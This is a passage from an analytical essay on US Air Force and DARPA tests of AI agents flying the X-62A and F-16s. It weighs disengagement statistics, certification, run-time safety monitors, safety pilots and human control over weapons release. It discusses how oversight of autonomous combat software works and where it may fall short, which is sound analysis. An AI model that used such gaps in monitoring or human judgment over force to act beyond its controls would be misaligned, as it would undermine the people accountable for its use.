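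His answer has considerable merit. Some fights deliberately began with the X-62A at a disadvantage, so losing one doesn't necessarily mean the agent flew badly. The early passes could not be won or lost. A single total would mix these with even fights, and it would depend as much on the test plan as on the software. Secrecy is also reasonable, because an adversary could use results broken down by situation to learn where the agents are weak.

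Hefron's reply is a good objection to publishing a single total, but the team could have reported results separately for each kind of starting position. Shield AI set thresholds for winning, so developers evidently thought it was worth measuring. DARPA had published the 5–0 score from the 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials, a far more artificial contest. ACE aimed to build trust in *combat* autonomy, and a pilot deciding whether to leave a fight to an agent needs to know both that it will not hit a friendly aircraft and how often it wins.

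Favourable summaries came out despite the secrecy. Hefron said the agents "performed well". Copp reported in May 2024 that some versions were already beating human pilots. Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, told The War Zone that his company's fighter agent wins 99.9% of its engagements, without saying against whom or whether they took place in simulation. Outsiders cannot check any of these claims, so the September flights provide almost no public evidence that AI fights better than a human pilot. The claims may still be true, and the secrecy is not evidence of poor results, since the Air Force classifies a great deal for ordinary reasons.

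They do support Hefron's narrower claim about safety. The team let experimental software fly a fighter close to another crewed aircraft over two weeks and reported no accident. That is good evidence for the testing method but weaker evidence for the agents, since the safety trips and safety pilots did not depend on the agents.

### The claim that pilots never had to step in

Kohler's announcement contains a more direct claim about the agents, that test pilots never needed to use the safety switch "during the dogfights". This counts in the agents' favour because dogfighting is among the most dangerous things fighter pilots practise, and the experts on board, who were watching closely, apparently saw nothing alarming enough to make them take over.

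Reporters at the briefing published a broader version. Defense News wrote that the two pilots in the cockpit never had to take over, and mentioned the 21 flights in its next sentence. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributed a similar statement to Hefron and applied it to the flights before the dogfights.

Suppose the broader version is correct and all 21 flights passed without a disengagement. A simple calculation, using the same logic as RAND's for self-driving cars, gives the highest disengagement rate that would still be reasonably consistent with such a record. If the chance of a disengagement on any one flight is *p*, the chance of 21 clean flights in a row is (1 − *p*)²¹. Setting that equal to 5% gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

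*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.13

So 21 flights without a disengagement could not rule out a true rate of about 13%, or roughly one flight in every seven or eight. The rate might be far lower, even zero, but 21 flights are too few to show it. The table gives the bound for other numbers of flights.

| Flights in a row without a disengagement | Upper bound on the rate per flight (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
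| 9 | 28% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 45 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the 21 flights include all 12 from December 2022, only nine took place in April and September 2023 combined, and only some of those were dogfights. The third row gives the approximate total after adding the about two dozen similar flights that Copp reported between September 2023 and May 2024, assuming those were clean too.

Each flight contained several engagements, but these shared weather, crew and often software, so they were not independent trials. Counting each one as a trial would lower the bound and make the result look more certain than it is.

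Even 13% is generous because, like RAND's calculation, it assumes the software never changes. In fact, agents from several developers flew, and the team kept changing them. Johns Hopkins APL has coordinated changes to the agents, test points, control laws and onboard software for every ACE flight test since late 2022. A clean flight in December 2022 is therefore only indirect evidence about the agent that flew the following September. It still has some value because later versions presumably kept much of what had worked, and the changes were meant as improvements. But a change can also introduce a fault, so the flights can't simply be added up as if they were repetitions of one experiment.

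The written announcement also covers only the dogfights, so the premise of 21 clean flights may be false. It mentions the pilots' safety switch but not the automatic trips, which Javorsek's measure would also count as disengagements. On a flight that PBS filmed, an agent was turning to defend itself against a virtual F-16 when someone in the control room said "it tripped it off", apparently meaning an automatic trip. The programme doesn't date the flight, which may not be one of the 21, but it illustrates how control can be taken from an agent without a pilot touching the switch. The trips may also make pilots slower to intervene, because a pilot who knows that the system will catch a dangerous manoeuvre can wait to see what the agent does.

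A disengagement on the X-62A may do no more than spoil a test point, and it is not an accident. A rate of 13% would be quite acceptable in an experimental programme, but much harder to accept in an aircraft with nobody on board to take over.

### Do the lessons carry over?

In the announcement, Gray said dogfighting was the problem the team had to solve so that it could begin testing AI in the air. He said that concluding from ACE that an AI can dogfight "misses the point", and that the lessons from dogfighting apply to "every task you could give to an autonomous system". Hefron agreed that the work was "not primarily about dogfighting".

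Much of what the team learned was about testing. Building up from virtual to real opponents, comparing flight data with simulation and changing software quickly would all be useful for an agent that never fires a gun. Later work on the X-62A supports Gray here. In a project called Have Remy, Lockheed Martin flew AI that evades missiles and said its engineers had developed and tested updates within hours, according to The Aviationist (2026). In April 2026 agents used live infrared sensor data to intercept another aircraft, and the jet completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School*. An AI agent has since flown one of the VENOM F-16s, which DARPA (2026) presents as building on the ACE flights.

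"Every task" goes too far, though. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, points out that VISTA at that time had no real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat. Without a sensor to find the F-16, the X-62A must have received its opponent's position some other way. An agent given that position learns nothing about searching for a target or coping with a false one. The infrared tests of April 2026 addressed part of this limitation, but they needed new equipment and new flights.

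Shield AI's overly aggressive agent gained a rule linking closing speed to distance, which is useful for gun attacks and perhaps for flying in formation, but irrelevant to jamming a radar. Asking pilots what looked wrong and then changing the training would help with almost any task. Hefron's next goal was for a human pilot and an AI pilot to fight as a team, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. One-against-one dogfights cannot test that kind of teamwork.

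The team's safety method is also harder to use elsewhere than Gray's remark implies, because it depended on a person in the back seat who could switch the agent off and fly home. Officials named the Collaborative Combat Aircraft as a main beneficiary of ACE, but those aircraft are uncrewed.

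## James Valpiani, Frank Kendall and their successors on safety, weapons and trust, 2024 to 2026

An aircraft with nobody on board needs something to replace the safety pilot. James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School until June 2025 and then moved to DARPA, spoke about this problem more directly than most of his colleagues. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall was more willing to trust the software, including with weapons.

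### Valpiani on certification

Valpiani told Prince that learned software needs "a more robust safety environment" before anyone can rely on it elsewhere, because it is hard to scrutinise and may respond differently to the same request. The X-62A provided one, and he said its limits meant the aircraft and crew were "never really at risk", however badly an agent performed.

His school also checked that agents obeyed human pilots' flight rules, first in simulation and then in the air. Maj. Gen. Evan Dertien, commander of the Air Force Test Center, told Prince that the work followed the Defense Department's five principles for AI, which he listed as responsible, repeatable, traceable, governable and equitable. The department's list has "reliable" where Dertien said "repeatable". An agent that takes a different path each time isn't repeatable, but it can still be reliable if every path is acceptable.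 Checking agents against flight rules is one way to test whether their paths are acceptable.

At the April 2024 press briefing, Valpiani said there was no route to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense. Certification normally requires engineers to trace software to written requirements and show that it meets them. A learned agent may have millions of weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. A good record on the X-62A does not qualify an agent to fly without the safety trips and safety pilot.

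Run-time assurance, which relies on an independent monitor, works best for limits that engineers can write as numbers, such as altitude, g-force or distance from another aircraft. It would help much less with judging whether a distant aircraft is hostile.

Valpiani expected programmes like ACE to augment people and not necessarily replace them, and gave the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system as an example. That system shows how automation can save a pilot without taking the pilot's job, but it contains no machine learning, so the certification problem he had described did not apply to it. He called the longer-term question of whether AI would replace pilots "speculative, almost philosophical" and left it to Air Force planners.

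By July 2026 Valpiani was a brigadier general managing DARPA's AIR programme, and an AI agent was flying one of the VENOM F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The VENOM kit lets the pilot change between human and AI control with a switch. Valpiani told DARPA that the team had automated the jet's flight controls and sensors without changing its core software. As on the X-62A, engineers kept a proven aircraft and added unproven software that a person can disconnect. VENOM also gives the Air Force several test aircraft, which Javorsek had wanted.

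In the same announcement, Valpiani said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform, and whether people could trust it, in the "extreme fog and friction" of war. As in 2024, he argued that the Air Force could test learned software safely, but did not say that it had proved the software trustworthy in combat. AIR's agents have a harder task than ACE's, which had to follow flight rules in a close fight. They must cope beyond visual range, where information may be missing or wrong. Valpiani did not mention certification in 2026, and VENOM can proceed without it because a pilot is still in the cockpit.

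### Kendall's flight

On 2 May 2024 Kendall flew in the X-62A's front seat for about an hour, with a safety pilot behind him. Copp, who covered the flight for the Associated Press, reported speeds above 550 mph and forces of 5 g as the jet and a human-piloted F-16 each tried to force the other into a vulnerable position. Copp also reported that the jets came within 1,000 feet of each other. ACE's training rules set that distance as the minimum separation, so either the figure is approximate or the jets were right at the limit.

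Hatch and Kozaitis write in *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls "throughout several test runs", though this does not cover the whole flight. Kendall said he had felt no apprehension, even when the jet began to manoeuvre aggressively.

"It's a security risk not to have it," Kendall told Copp. The case for it rests largely on numbers and cost. China's air force was on course to outnumber America's and was building up its own uncrewed aircraft, while better air defences and electronic warfare were making expensive crewed fighters more vulnerable. The F-35 programme alone would cost an estimated $1.7 trillion. Kendall thought the Air Force should move towards smaller, cheaper jets flown by AI, and it planned a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed warplanes, with the first operating by 2028.

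This is a good argument for developing the technology early, since a country that waits for a rival to field it may not catch up. It is less useful for judging how soon the software will be fit to use. Copp also reported no indication that China had found a way to test such AI outside a simulator, so in 2024 the risk lay mainly in the future. Kendall described a race in which "we must keep running", and a race gives both sides a reason to cut testing short.

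Copp also reported that Kendall had seen enough to trust the AI, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons in war. The flight gave him little basis for that trust, because he saw an agent manoeuvre well against a known opponent but did not see one find a target, work out whether it was an enemy or decide whether to shoot. Chase Kohler, the spokesman for the Edwards test wing, later told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in the 2024 tests humans locked on to the targets while the AI flew the aircraft.

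### Who decides to fire

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which Copp quoted in the same report, has warned of "serious concerns about ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software" and wants an urgent international political response. Better flying would not resolve these concerns, because a sensor could still misidentify a civilian aircraft as a military one. If the software then fired, it would be unclear who should be held responsible for the deaths. Many opponents of autonomous weapons also think it is wrong for a machine to make life-and-death decisions, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a person.

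Kendall replied that there would always be human oversight when weapons are used. He had also said he'd trust the AI with the decision to launch them. The two statements are consistent if oversight means that humans set the rules and supervise while the AI chooses when to fire, but many critics object to that arrangement. If he meant that a human would approve every shot, the AI would not be making the launch decision.

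The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, leaves room for both meanings. The Pentagon says the January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must also have performed adequately under realistic conditions. A 2018 government white paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, calls "appropriate" a flexible term with no single fixed level. A person who approves each missile launch would satisfy the requirement for human judgment. A person who decides in advance where and against what the weapon may be used might also satisfy it, depending on the weapon and the situation.

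The Air Force has publicly committed to the stricter arrangement for its new uncrewed fighters. On 15 July 2026, Edwards Air Force Base announced that Anduril's YFQ-44A, a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile. The missile was inert and the target was simulated, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, officials promised that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator would decide to release one.

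Gen. Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes, said in the same release that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". He probably meant that the operator orders the shot and the aircraft performs the steps that follow. But "parameters" could also mean conditions the pilot sets beforehand, and the release does not explain what the operator decided or when.

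The test is reasonable evidence that a human can control a CCA's missile launch when the target is digital and the data link works. Combat would be harder because the operator might have only seconds to judge the aircraft's information, and jamming might cut the link before an order arrived. If the aircraft then holds its fire, it keeps the promise but at some military disadvantage, which will create pressure to relax the promise. The matter is becoming urgent. Rogoway (2026) reported on 30 November, in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, that a second type, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, had since fired an AIM-120 and that the Air Force had ordered both types into production. The Air Force wants at least 500 first-generation CCAs by 2032.

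Kendall's assurance also depended on policies that his successors can change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. In *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Freedberg (2026) described the update as part of a sweeping revision of earlier guardrails on military AI. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary that a rushed update could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He feared that adversaries might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident and get allies to restrict American access to their bases.

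The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to write the existing standard into law. Its draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would stop the Pentagon from dropping the requirement on its own, but the draft keeps the word "appropriate".

### Pacini on delay and Wickert on surprises

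Lt. Col. Michael Pacini had to weigh speed against testing as commander of the 416th Flight Test Squadron and director of the Airpower Foundations Combined Test Force, which includes the Emerging Technologies unit. Prince does not identify him as an X-62A pilot. Pacini told Prince that without any testing the Air Force would be "shifting all the risk to our operational warfighters", but that if it tested endlessly it would keep reducing the risk and never deliver anything.

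There is a realistic danger that testing of learned software never ends. The RAND arithmetic that Javorsek cited implies that it could take decades to show through flight hours alone that an accident is rare, so at some point somebody has to accept the remaining uncertainty. Pacini wanted a balance of "diligence and agility" but did not say how much uncertainty would be acceptable. He said that readiness for AI depends on infrastructure, processes and policy as well as hardware, and that the Emerging Technologies unit was working on how to test autonomy.

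Brig. Gen. Doug Wickert, who commanded the 412th Test Wing, which includes the school, was much more cautious than Kendall about replacing pilots. He told reporters in December 2024 that complete reliance on "robotized warfare" might come someday but was "centuries away", according to Defense One's *Robot reality check*. He was responding to a claim by Elon Musk, then an adviser to President-elect Trump, that crewed fighters were antiquated and overpriced. Wickert cited the complexity of war, the immaturity of the technology and ethical questions, including whether wars become more likely when humans are no longer involved.

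No flight test could support a forecast of centuries, and later events make it look far too long. Within two years the Air Force had ordered uncrewed fighters into production, and an AI agent had used live sensor data to intercept another aircraft. Wickert's more modest point, that the Air Force will need crewed aircraft for years, has held up better, because CCAs can manoeuvre on their own but take direction from crewed fighters.

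The Air Force was testing at least 12 AI agents at Edwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force leveraging AI flight experiments to inform future testing efforts*, and they sometimes did "unexpected things" in the air. Wickert said there were still gaps between digital tests and the real world. The Air Force was using the agents to learn how to test and train later software, and would not put them directly into CCAs. It would give CCAs "varying levels of autonomy" as trust grew.

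Eight months earlier, DARPA had claimed in its video about the dogfights that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight, Breaking Defense reported. That claim and Wickert's can both be true, because an agent can surprise everyone on board and still stay above the minimum altitude and well clear of the other jet. DARPA was also describing the ACE dogfights, while Wickert was talking about a later and larger group of agents. But he gave no examples in either report of his briefing, and without knowing how many surprises there were or how close each came to a limit, outsiders can't tell how wide the agents' safety margin was.

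### Missile evasion and a strange left turn

Have Remy, the missile-evasion project on the X-62A, is a good example of what Wickert may have had in mind. Students at the Test Pilot School worked on the agents with Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works. The threat was a simulated surface-to-air missile, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026).

According to Aerospace America, Lockheed built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations whose conditions varied at random, a technique called domain randomisation. This addresses the brittleness that Javorsek had worried about, because an agent trained on many slightly different simulated jets is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. The best agents moved up to more detailed simulators, and at least five flew the real aircraft during about half a dozen flights in autumn 2025.

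The crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent flew until it escaped the simulated missile, was hit by it, or exceeded a safety limit. Then the crew took over.

Capt. Young Wu, a fighter pilot who took part, said the agents mostly did what he expected, such as rolling 180 degrees and pulling, or weaving. Sometimes they did things a fighter pilot would not recognise as missile evasion. 1st Lt. James Wang, a flight test engineer, recalled an agent that turned left by banking right and pushing, where a pilot would have banked left and pulled. Pushing produces negative g, which lifts the crew out of their seats. People tolerate it badly, so pilots avoid it, but an agent has no reason to unless its designers build one into the training. The manoeuvre might be sensible in an uncrewed aircraft.

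OJ Sanchez, the head of Skunk Works, told Defense One that the aircraft had responded "in a tactically appropriate way to keep the pilot alive". The participants described a narrower aim, which was to find out whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to flight. Some scenarios made escape impossible. All the participants thought the behaviour had carried over. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) supports this with more than 100 test points, but gives no figures for how closely the flights matched the simulations or how often the agents survived.

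### The April 2026 tests and the plans for AIR

Have Remy's missile was simulated, and the X-62A had long lacked its own sensors for finding an opponent. The school has begun an upgrade that is adding a radar, more computing power and modern data links. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* that Col. Maryann Karlen, the school's commandant, called the aircraft "the bridge" between human-centred aviation and uncrewed combat. The school sees the X-62A as an aircraft for development work, while the VENOM jets test autonomy in more operational settings. More elaborate flights should resume in early 2027, after the radar is installed.

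The 27 infrared-guided intercepts of April 2026, which Lockheed Martin announced in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), were part of a test programme called HAVE HEAT. The target was a T-38, a crewed training jet. DefenseScoop noted that earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. This time the AI also locked on to the target, which humans had done in 2024. Locking on is still very different from deciding whether an aircraft is hostile, which the AI did not have to do because the testers already knew what they wanted it to intercept.

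Lt. Col. Joshua Strafaccia, the school's dean of faculty for research, said the work "bridges a capability gap" and would let the school test advanced autonomy faster, which is a fair description of a first demonstration. A Lockheed executive went further, saying in a company press release quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine that the AI could do the job "reliably". The 27 completed intercepts don't give a success rate without the number of attempts. Even if every attempt succeeded, the true failure rate could still be about 10%, by the method used earlier for disengagements.

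A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, may matter more for aircraft without a safety pilot. The school put another company's agent on the X-62A and tested improved safety rules meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user. Karlen praised the speed of the two programmes, whose ground tests took less than three months, but Kohler reported no results for the safety rules.

Lt. Col. Patrick Highland, who took over AIR from Valpiani in July 2026, wants "dominant autonomy for beyond-visual-range, multi-ship combat". His programme will test several AI agents on the VENOM F-16s, then move on to multi-aircraft flights. DARPA also wants models that predict real flights better, and expects that human pilots will eventually command teams of uncrewed aircraft.

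Highland's own research on the L-29 jets had measured trust partly by how often a pilot looked outside to check on the autonomy. A pilot commanding aircraft many miles away cannot do that and will have to rely on a display for the aircraft's positions and any information they have about the enemy. If a sensor is wrong, the display may be wrong too.
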